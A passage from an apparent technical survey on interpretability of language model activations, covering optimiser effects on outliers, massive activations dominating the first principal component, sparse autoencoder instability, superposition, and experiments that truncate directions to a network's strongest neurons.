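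Muon is a newer optimiser that does not rescale individual parameters. If the gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ, which gives all the singular directions equal strength. Rotating the gradient matrix rotates the update in the same way. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Muon on models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens.

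| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon for all parameters | 361 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings and two architectural changes | 0.04 |

One architectural change is to use a single scale in each normalisation layer. The other adds learned matrices next to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. These matrices spread any outliers over many coordinates. With only one of the two changes, excess kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on which was used. The full method averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for Adam. Park and colleagues also used it to train a model on a trillion tokens, and the model remained free of outliers.

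Changing the optimiser late has less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam in distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks, but the differences were small.

Two models with nearly equal ability can therefore differ greatly in how much their individual coordinates matter. Truncating a residual-stream component may work well in one model and no better than truncating a random direction in the other, so successful truncation may reflect the training method as much as what the model has learned.

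### When one component holds most of the variance

The most extreme outliers are massive activations, which occur in only a few coordinates and at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers produce them. These activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. When a head's function isn't useful for an input, the head can attend to these tokens instead.

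Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how these values affect PCA and SAEs. They collected middle-layer activations from ten language models on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. PC1 accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

Much of this variance can come from very few tokens. The table shows PC1's share before and after excluding the first position of each sequence and recomputing the component.

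| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Excluding the first position is not always enough, because massive activations can occur elsewhere. In Gemma-2-2B, also excluding special tokens such as start markers lowers PC1's share of the variance to 14.9%. When Llama is run without its usual start marker, PC1 still holds 91% of the variance after the first position is excluded. In Qwen3-8B, excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors lowers the share at an early layer from 99.7% to 2.9%.

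Short sequences exaggerate the effect because first tokens make up a larger share of their tokens. Delisle and Tan cut their texts to at most 128 tokens. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance with sequences of 128 tokens and 33% with sequences of 2,049.

The share also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M it rises from 5% at the embeddings to 93% after the fourth layer, then falls to 45% near the end and to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it stays between about 4% and 5% at every depth, so the dominant component comes from training.

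### What PC1 represents in these models

In Pythia-1.4B, PC1's score has a correlation above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector. PC1 contains little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news article. Classifiers given only PC1 averaged 38–40% accuracy in eight models, not far above the roughly 35% expected from guessing. Classifiers given the full activations averaged 79–86%, and removing PC1 from the activations made practically no difference.

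Yet the models depend on PC1. Replacing its score with the overall average raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61 nats and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44. Replacing it with the average score at the same token position left Llama's loss unchanged and raised GPT-2's by only 0.004. These two models therefore depend on how the PC1 score varies with position, but hardly on how it varies between texts. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, so position explains only part of its dependence on PC1.

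The signal comes largely from specific early layers. Removing the PC1 direction from the output of a single early MLP raised Llama's loss to 10.9 and Qwen's to 10.1, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

These results qualify the claim in *S2D* that extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation rather than necessary to the model. The experiments with other optimisers show that a model can learn to work without massive activations, but removing them from a model that has learned to use them can severely damage it.

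Large variance also doesn't imply a close connection to the model's next prediction. Guda measured the angle between the main axes of variation across prompts and the output direction of the token the model predicts, and found that it averaged 84 to 87 degrees. Random directions in such large spaces are usually within about a degree of 90, so the axes are slightly aligned with the output direction.

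### How SAEs reconstruct PC1

PC1 is well defined when it holds most of the variance, but an SAE can reconstruct it in many ways. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction orthogonal to it. Two latents could have the decoder directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

When the activation values are equal, the parts along u cancel and only v remains. This holds for any choice of u and any angle θ below 90 degrees. A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activation values, so its training objective has the same value for all these solutions.

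Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds and compared the latents. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other run. They also ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47% of all latents were shared between runs, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones were. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

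Each model had 38 to 106 unstable latents, about 1% of the active dictionary, and they were partly aligned with PC1. Other researchers had already found SAE latents aligned with PC1 in Gemma, as described later. At most 2.6% of the unstable latents recurred in another run. Their apparent importance came mostly from the cancellation. Removing only the part of each top latent outside PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models, even though the SAE's reconstruction of PC1 stayed the same.

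Penalising large activation values should favour latents that point straight along PC1, because partly aligned ones need larger values to contribute the same amount along PC1. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the shared proportion of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, and most became reproducible, rather than being replaced by one aligned latent. The penalty makes the solution more stable, but the two-latent picture doesn't fully explain how.

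PC1 also distorts the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share outside PC1

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the fraction of total variance along PC1 is w = 0.99888. The SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but this is only 0.04% of the total, so they could be reported as explaining 99.96% of the variance.

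The remedy is to subtract PC1 from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add PC1 back to its output. In the affected models, this raised the proportion of the top 50 latents that were shared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. In Qwen, replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the model's loss by 44% less than it did without the remedy.

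In automated tests, descriptions became better at predicting a latent's activity for GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen, but worse for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The proportion of shared latents across the whole dictionary remained between 44% and 68%.

### SAEs compared with 64 principal components

Delisle and Tan also compared how well their SAEs and PCA explain the variance outside PC1. Fixed PCA uses PC2 to PC65 on every token. Adaptive PCA chooses the 64 components with the largest squared scores for each token. The SAEs use up to 64 latents per token. The table shows the percentage of variance outside PC1 that each method leaves unexplained.

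| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE | SAE trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66% | 53% | 23% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% | 20% |

Part of the SAEs' advantage comes from choosing different directions for different tokens, which considerably reduces error even with PCA. The rest comes from the learned dictionary, which has four times as many directions as the layer has units. Because SAEs have more directions to choose from for each of their 64 coefficients, the comparison is not at equal description length.

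On the data used to fit it, PCA gives the lowest squared error of any method that uses the same 64 directions for every input. Truncating PC2 to PC65 to their largest weights can therefore at best match the fixed-PCA result, even with optimal scores and loadings. This limit applies only to reconstruction, and a component can be useful for other reasons.

### What truncating PC1 would reveal

If massive activations create PC1, a few coordinates should be enough to reproduce it. Suppose 1% of tokens have an extra 1,000 in one coordinate and an extra 500 in another, and all 4,096 coordinates have independent noise of variance 1. PC1 then holds about 75% of the variance, and its only nonzero weights are 0.89 and 0.45, so truncating it to those two coordinates leaves it unchanged.

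This result can fail if the other coordinates also shift by small amounts. If each of them shifts by 5 on the same tokens, the two largest weights keep 92% of the energy. If each shifts by 20, the two weights keep only 43%, and the truncated direction's cosine with the full direction drops to 0.66. PC1's share of the variance does not distinguish these cases.

The scores are much less sensitive. Even with shifts of 20, the truncated and full scores correlate above 0.999 because both identify the unusual 1% of tokens. Among the remaining tokens, the correlation is only 0.66. Researchers should therefore also calculate the correlation without that 1%, since a very high correlation over all tokens can hide a poor match on ordinary text.

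Delisle and Tan report how much variance PC1 holds but not its individual weights, so their results don't confirm that PC1 is concentrated in a few coordinates. Other evidence makes this plausible. In a model with 160 million parameters, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found an outlier in a fixed coordinate, with an excess kurtosis of 81. When the model had a separate, protected channel for its output, the outlier reappeared there in the same coordinate, mainly on the start token. But neither kurtosis nor the location of one outlier determines PC1's weights. Adding up the largest squared weights would show how concentrated PC1 is in any particular model.

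The closest direct observation comes from FLUX.1, a text-to-image transformer with 12 billion parameters. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) measured the variance of each principal component and each residual-stream coordinate. A few dozen components held most of the variance, and these high-variance dimensions were aligned with individual coordinates. The paper calls this "perplexing" and suggests that the coordinates might be related to known outlier dimensions or might encode image embeddings, noise or position, but it does not test these explanations.

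Their SAE experiments are consistent with this. Without normalisation, more than 99% of the latents never became useful, and the rest were concentrated in a small subspace. Rescaling the principal components to equal variance reduced the proportion of useless latents to below 30%. Rescaling the original coordinates without PCA performed similarly, as expected if the high-variance directions already lie along coordinates.

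If a few coordinates reproduce PC1 in a language model, they are the coordinates where the model's massive activations occur. Knowing them could be useful for studying attention sinks or compressing the model. It would not show that those coordinates represent a concept, because PC1 contains so little information about the text.

The components that remain after removing the tokens with massive activations are more relevant to a search for concepts. In GPT-2, the largest of these components holds only 3.9% of the variance, and massive activations give no reason to expect it to truncate well. Comparing how much energy truncation keeps in the model's own coordinates with how much it keeps after a random rotation would show whether those coordinates help.

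## What happens when a layer holds more features than units

In a factor model, a few common factors explain the values of many units. Many researchers suspect that the layers of a language model instead represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. The features' directions must then overlap, because a layer with d units has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. This overlap makes a score computed from few units noisier, and it can also mean that the full component doesn't correspond to any single feature.

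### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n feature values, many of them zero. A matrix W compresses the list to d units, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

h = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_n w_n

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more important features counting for more.

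Without the ReLU, the network behaves like PCA, representing the d most important features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how often the features are active. Given five features and two units, the network kept only two features when all five were usually active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

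In a regular pentagon, a feature with value 1 produces a reading of 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative bias b can remove the small positive ones. When several features are active at once, their readings add up, so the arrangement works well only if this rarely happens. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same model, also describes an intermediate state where a network represents more features than it has units but still drops some.

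Neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that each have their own unit. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the directions remain orthogonal.

Direct evidence from large models is limited. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the output matrices of four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each matrix has tens of thousands of vectors, one per token, in at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared cosine between these vectors was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as it would be for random directions. But this analysis treats each token as a feature, and as Shi and colleagues point out, it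 doesn't measure the intermediate layers.

### The factor-model assumptions, one by one

Suppose a layer of 4,096 units represents 40,960 features. Each feature has a random direction of length one and a value of 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Each is active on about one token in 410, independently of the others, so a typical token has about 100 active features.

The theorems on truncation assume that the number of factors stays fixed however wide the layer is. This layer has ten features per unit, so its 4,096 components are too few for each feature to have its own. One could treat a few strong features as the factors and the rest as noise, but the noise would then have to meet the theorems' remaining conditions.

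The factors must also be pervasive, so their loadings can't shrink toward zero as the layer widens. Here each feature accounts for only 0.002% of the variance, and this share shrinks if the number of features grows with the layer. A score that uses all 4,096 units of a feature's own direction correlates only 0.30 with the feature. Other weights hardly help. A bound in Shi and colleagues implies that if the features are independent and have equal variance, linear readouts explain on average at most d/n of a feature's variance, which is 10% here, or a correlation of about 0.32.

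A nonlinear readout can do much better than a linear one. The simplest case in the survey has two features in a single unit, with h = f₁ − f₂. PC1 is the unit itself, and it explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Applying ReLU to h and to −h recovers both features exactly, except when both are active. However, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover every combination of two or more active features, even where a slower method that solves for the active features can.

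The third assumption, weakly correlated noise, limits the sum of each unit's absolute noise covariances with the others. With n features in random directions, the noise in two units has a typical correlation of 1/√n, so the sum is about 0.8d/√n times one unit's noise variance, or 16 times in this example. If the layer widens and keeps ten features per unit, the sum grows in proportion to √d, which violates the assumption. The violation is fairly harmless because the correlations have random signs and mostly cancel, so the noise variance along any direction is at most about 1.7 times the average.

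Training doesn't assign directions to features at random, however, which undermines the assumption that loadings are independent of the factors. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions. Features that always occurred together had orthogonal directions if there was room, and neighbouring ones otherwise.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a similar dependence with real text. They trained a toy network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 words occur in a Wikipedia passage. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames reasonably well in real passages, but hardly at all when each word was the only input. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles".

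The noise is therefore correlated with the feature, which the theorems also rule out. This can raise the correlation between score and feature, but the score will also be high in passages about the band that don't contain the word. The toy network suppresses many of these false positives with its ReLU and negative bias, which a principal component's score lacks.

### How truncation increases interference

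Let u be the direction of length one that computes the score. On a token where feature 1 has the value f₁, the score is

u·h = (u·w₁)f₁ + Σ (u·wⱼ)fⱼ, summed over the other features

If the other directions are random, each u·wⱼ has mean zero and variance 1/d. With 100 other features active at strength 1, the sum has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, whether u has weight on all the units or only a few.

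Truncation instead weakens the first term. If u is w₁ cut to its largest weights, u·w₁ is the cosine c between the truncated and full directions. Dividing the score by c restores the feature to strength 1 but multiplies the interference by 1/c. The table uses the cosines calculated earlier for Gaussian weights, and its last column is based on the assumption that the interference is normally distributed.

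| Units kept | Cosine | Standard deviation of interference | Correlation with the feature | Share of tokens scoring above 0.5 that contain the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (all) | 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 78% |
| 205 (5%) | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 41 (1%) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 1% |

The full direction is a usable detector despite its low correlation, because a cut-off at 0.5 removes most of the interference. When only the 5% of units with the largest weights are kept, nearly all the tokens above this cut-off are false positives. Raising the cut-off to 1 increases the share of correct tokens to 77%, but misses half of the feature's occurrences. When only 1% of the units are kept, just 4% of the tokens above the higher cut-off are correct.

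These are averages over random sets of active features. A typical overlap between two directions is only 0.016, but if all 100 overlaps had the same sign, the interference would be 1.6, more than the feature's own strength.

Interference is more damaging when the noise in the kept units is correlated. Suppose the m kept units have equal weights and equally large noise. Let r be the average noise correlation between two units, counted as positive when it makes their errors add up in the score. Averaging the units, with their signs, multiplies the noise variance of a single unit by

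[1 + (m − 1)r] / m

With independent noise this is 1/m, which shrinks towards zero. Otherwise it can't fall below r.

| Units kept | Independent noise | Noise with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.024 | 0.073 |
| 205 | 0.0049 | 0.055 |
| 410 | 0.0024 | 0.052 |
| 4,096 | 0.0002 | 0.050 |

At 205 units, the correlated noise has about 11 times the variance of independent noise. Using a hundred times as many units as in the first row reduces the correlated noise by less than a third.

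This kind of noise is equivalent to a second feature that pushes all the kept units in the same direction as the first, as related features may well do. In Prieto and colleagues' network, the direction for "Christmas" was aligned with the directions for the months in which the word is common, so "December" also raised the reading for "Christmas". Keeping more units doesn't help if the overlap extends across all of them, but if it is concentrated in the units with the largest weights, the full direction may cancel much of the interference that the truncated one picks up.

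### Why components mix features

So far the feature's direction was known, but PCA has to find it from the covariance matrix. For independent features with the same variance σ², that matrix is

Σ = σ²WWᵀ

Shi and colleagues show that n vectors of length one have the smallest possible total squared overlap exactly when WWᵀ = (n/d)I. In these arrangements, including the regular pentagon, the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the data vary equally in every direction and PC1 is arbitrary. As a network gets better at separating equally active features, PCA therefore has less information for finding them.

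Random feature directions make the variances of the components slightly unequal. In the example with 40,960 features, random matrix theory puts these variances between about 0.47 and 1.73 times the average, so PC1 holds only 0.04% of the total variance. Its typical cosine with a feature is 0.021, compared with 0.016 for a random direction, and its highest cosine with any feature is about 0.09. PC1 is a mixture of tens of thousands of features, none of which dominates.

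Truncating such a component also loses the advantage that scores had in the factor model. When all directions have the same variance, the correlation between truncated and full scores is no higher than the cosine between the truncated and full weight vectors. Keeping the top 1% of Gaussian weights then gives a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.89 in the earlier one-factor example. Keeping more units raises the correlation, but the full scores are themselves a mixture of features.

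PCA can separate features whose variances differ clearly. For example, suppose the directions of two independent features have a cosine of 0.1. If the features have equal variance, PC1 points along the sum of the two directions and PC2 along their difference, so PC1 has a cosine of 0.74 with each feature. If one feature has four times the variance of the other, PC1 lies within two degrees of the stronger feature, and PC2 has a cosine of 0.99 with the weaker one.

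With many features, such gaps are likely only among the strongest ones. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies are roughly inversely proportional to their rank. If features behave similarly, the most common feature is active twice as often as the second, but the 100th is active only 1% more often than the 101st. Because of the background from other features, a single feature in the 40,960-feature example would also need about four times the typical variance before PC1 began to align with it.

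Correlated features can also produce a strong component that combines several features. Suppose ten rare features have orthogonal directions and are always active together, with strengths that vary independently between 0 and 1. Any two correlate at about 0.75, and PC1 is the sum of all ten, with about 78% of their variance. It shows that the group is active, but not which features are strong.

Sometimes the network itself represents only a mixture of features. When the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had room for only one of two correlated features a and b, they stored (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference. Elhage and colleagues describe PCA and superposition as strategies that trade off, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition.

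### Evidence for a few separate factors

Some networks do concentrate their activations in few dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes that ran in parallel. Each of the 432 tokens stood for one combination of the processes' outputs, so nothing in the data showed that there were five processes.

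To predict the next token, a model has to estimate the current state of each of five processes, and each process has a three-dimensional state space. Representing all combinations jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while representing the processes separately takes only two dimensions each, or ten in total. After training, 11 principal components held 95% of the variance in a residual stream of 120 coordinates. A joint representation would have needed 135 components to hold the same share. Models with 480 coordinates, which had enough room for the joint representation, gave similar results.

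To find each process's subspace, the researchers varied that process's outputs while holding the other four fixed, then ran PCA on the resulting activations. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they barely overlapped.

Replacing some tokens with random ones makes separate representations less accurate. Models trained on such data still started with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training, when the corruption was strong enough. This suggests that training favours separate factors even when they make predictions somewhat less accurate. Simpler recurrent networks showed the same tendency, but less consistently.

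Truncation should preserve scores well when, for example, a layer's variance lies in ten orthogonal directions with similar variance and Gaussian weights. The other nine directions affect a truncated component's score only through its small overlap with them. Keeping 12 of 120 units gives a correlation of about 0.95 with the full score, and keeping 41 of 4,096 gives 0.99. In contrast, for the 40,960 features in random directions, keeping 41 units gave a correlation of only 0.09 with the feature.

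But these networks represented five processes with at least 120 coordinates, so superposition wasn't necessary. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that larger models also separate factors, and say that finding the subspaces without knowing the factors will require new tools. Ordinary PCA may not be enough, because it can mix orthogonal factors that have similar variance.

### When PCA and truncation could work in a large model

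A large model could combine both patterns, with a few strong factors and many weaker features in superposition. A word experiment by Prieto and colleagues provides some evidence for this. In a network with 800 units, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words at the chosen threshold of R² = 0.5. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear readout. Frequent or strongly correlated features are therefore the most promising targets for PCA.

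Some features may not correspond to single components. The twelve months, for example, form a circle in the first two principal components of their directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings for days of the week in language models, whereas truth appears to have a single direction. The two components that span a circle have nearly equal variance, so their individual axes are arbitrary, and it would make little sense to truncate and name each one separately.

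Two studies looked for low-dimensional factors in more realistic settings. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text that another model had generated while being steered through eight hidden states. A linear regression on the trained model's residual stream recovered a noisy version of the best possible estimate of the current state. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, which was trained on ordinary text, and found 13 groups of SAE latents that might represent such estimates. Five passed at least one test of whether the group carried predictive information beyond its individual latents, and no control group did. The paper calls this preliminary evidence. Both methods relied on more than PCA, since the first used knowledge of the hidden states and the second started from an SAE.

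PCA is more promising on narrow data. Elhage and colleagues suggest that features active in one kind of input may overlap little with one another, even if the layer as a whole is in superposition. Varying one property of a prompt and holding the rest fixed, as in the experiment with five processes, also keeps constant features out of the component, because PCA subtracts the mean. Those features interfere when someone applies the component to ordinary text, so a truncated component that works well on the narrow prompts needs a separate test there.

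## Experiments that keep only a network's strongest neurons

The principal components of MLP activations are a more natural target for truncation than those of the residual stream, because MLP neurons have fixed axes. But a search of arXiv found no study that truncates the principal components of a network's activations to their largest-weight units and tests the result for recovery or meaning. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that truncate other kinds of directions or rank units by something other than component weight.

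### Truncating the difference between two averages

The nearest experiment truncates a difference-in-means direction. To get one, a researcher averages a model's activations over two sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other. Call the result r. If the sets are equally large, pooling them gives the covariance matrix

Σ = Σ_within + ¼rrᵀ

where Σ_within is the average covariance matrix inside the two sets. PC1 lies close to r if ¼‖r‖² is much larger than the variance along any direction within the sets, which can happen with narrow prompts that differ in a single respect. If the prompts vary more in length or topic, PC1 will follow that variation instead.

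In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) truncated residual-stream directions in four language models. Keeping 95% of the energy took about half of the coordinates, and interventions with the truncated directions retained more than 90% of their full effect. They regard this as a sign that the directions are partly aligned with the coordinates.

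The Gaussian benchmark from earlier suggests otherwise. For Gaussian weights, 95% of the energy lies in the largest 55% of coordinates. The four models needed between 51% and 54%, so their directions are barely more concentrated than random ones. The large remaining effect is also unsurprising. If S is the set of kept coordinates, the truncated score preserves this share of the average difference between the two sets of prompts:

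Σ rⱼ² over S ÷ Σ rⱼ² over all coordinates

This is the energy kept, so 95% of the separation survives wherever the coordinate axes lie.

As a control, Siu and colleagues rotated the direction at random but left the activations in their original coordinates, and the effect almost vanished. But a randomly rotated direction points somewhere else, so it would fail even without truncation. Rotating the activations along with the direction would preserve the full direction's effect and isolate the effect of truncation. Their intervention also used the kept coordinates only to compute the score and still changed the activations along the full direction, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing activations along a truncated direction.

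*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that dropping up to about 40% of a similar direction's coordinates at random, or up to about 80% if the smallest were dropped first, also preserved most of its effect. Beyond 80%, choosing which coordinates to keep by their estimated causal effect worked best. Keeping the largest half is a weak test of whether the largest weights are the right ones to keep, because keeping a random 60% already preserves most of the effect.

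### Ranking neurons by how well they predict a label

Researchers began ranking neurons long before they used SAEs. They often used probes, which are classifiers that predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. In 2018, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of linear probes to rank neurons in translation and language models. "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (2023), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, limited each probe to k neurons and varied k. They found that many features in early layers required combinations of neurons that each responded to several things. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as the language of a text.

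Accuracy naturally rises with the number of neurons, even if no neuron is dedicated to the label. Suppose two classes are equally common, and each neuron's average activation differs between them by δ standard deviations. With independent Gaussian noise, the best classifier that uses m such neurons has

accuracy = Φ(√m · δ/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 0.5, one neuron gives 60%, ten give 79% and fifty give 96%. Fifty neurons can therefore predict a label very well although each one is only slightly better than guessing.

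In 2022, Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov criticised the common practice of testing a neuron ranking with the same probe that produced it, because the result depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the quality of the ranking. In the example above, if every neuron in the layer has δ = 0.5, any fifty neurons reach 96% accuracy, so that accuracy does not support the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov also showed that the neurons containing information about a label are not necessarily the ones whose information the network uses.

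One can cut a classifier's weights after training or train it with few weights from the start. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) compared a dense final layer with one trained to be sparse, keeping only the k features with the largest weights in each. Both layers used the same features, but the sparse layer's top k summarised the network's decisions better. This agrees with the French food data, where PC2's large weights were suitable only in combination with its small ones.

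### Features limited to one percent of the neurons

Without labels, one can look for neurons that are often active together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a matrix of MLP activations as

A ≈ ZY

A has one row for each neuron and one column for each token. Each column of Z is a feature, a list of values for all the neurons, and each row of Y gives how strongly one feature contributes to each token. Entries can be negative in Z but not in Y, so features can only be added to an activation vector.

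Each training step includes four operations:

- Compute the best Z for the current Y, which is AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable.
- Keep the largest p% of the entries in each feature, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero.
- Multiply each entry of Y by the square root of the matching entry of ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) ÷ ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y), where the subscripts mark the positive and negative parts of a matrix.
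- Rescale each feature's contributions to length one and adjust the feature to leave ZY unchanged.

The multiplier in the third operation is never negative, so the entries of Y stay non-negative.

The second operation is truncation, but the method applies it throughout training. After each cut, the contributions and the remaining entries can adjust, much as in Shen and Huang's sparse PCA. Truncating a principal component only once doesn't allow this adjustment.

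Shafran and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100, 200, 300 or 400 features per layer. Their main dataset had only 200 sentences, which a language model had written to illustrate 20 concepts. They set p to 1% for the two larger models, which leaves 143 of 14,336 neurons in Llama, and to 5% for GPT-2.

#### Detecting concepts

To test whether a feature responds to a recognisable concept, GPT-4o-mini described the inputs on which it was strongest. The researchers then generated five sentences that matched the description and five unrelated ones. They measured the cosine similarity between the feature and each token's activations, took the highest value in each sentence, and computed

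detection score = log(average for matching sentences ÷ average for unrelated sentences)

More than 75% of the features had a positive score. The features performed about as well as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs with 100 latents that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences. The 100-latent SAEs are a weak comparison, because they were difficult to tune and SAEs normally train on far more data.

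The factorization uses the features in Z to rebuild the activations, so the zeros it adds are in the loadings. The cosine similarity then uses the same sparse vectors as weights. The positive scores show that a weighted sum of about 1% of Llama's neurons can detect a concept in new sentences.

#### Steering with the features

For the steering test, the researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that" and added a multiple of one feature as it generated text. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations each, and GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at each feature's best setting.

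The sparse features outperformed both kinds of SAE at every layer tested. They often matched or exceeded difference-in-means directions, which Shafran and colleagues computed from 72 sentences about each concept and 72 neutral ones. On 50 examples, human ratings agreed well with the model's (rank correlation 0.8). But the absolute scores were low, with Llama's averages ranging from 0.10 to 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer.

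The comparison left out PCA because earlier work had found it weaker than SAEs in causal tests. Without PCA, the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage over SAEs comes from sparsity in the neurons, the non-negative contributions or working inside the MLP.

#### Changing the number of neurons

An appendix reports Llama results for different values of p, which is the closest available test of how many neurons a feature needs. The table averages the reported scores over six layers for detection and five for steering.

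| Neurons kept in each feature | Detection score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (143) | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| 5% (717) | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 10% (1,434) | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Keeping 1% of neurons gave the best steering score at all five layers. For detection, keeping 10% scored highest at four of the six layers, but 1% had a higher average because it did much better at the other two. Shafran and colleagues call 1% optimal for both tests, but their figures support this only for steering.

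The differences are small compared with the variation between features. At layer 23, for example, the steering score falls from 0.45 at 1% to 0.34 at 10%, while the standard deviation across features is about 0.30. The score falls at every layer, so the benefit for steering may well be real, though modest.

The appendix doesn't test a version that keeps all 14,336 neurons, so it shows that 143 neurons do about as well as 1,434 but not how much either loses compared with the full set. Each value of p also has its own newly fitted features and descriptions, so the scores don't measure what happens to a single feature as it loses neurons.

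#### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues also found that the features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and that each day had additional neurons of its own. They amplified the shared and day-specific neurons separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens.

Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and usually lowered the others. The exceptions were small, with Thursday's neurons raising Wednesday's logit by 0.6 and Saturday's raising Sunday's by 0.7.

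A simple model shows what PCA would do with such features. Suppose a token that names a day activates the core pattern c plus one of seven patterns e₁, …, e₇. All eight patterns have the same length and use different neurons, the days are equally common, and they are rare in the text. The direction with the most variance is then

c + (e₁ + … + e₇)/7

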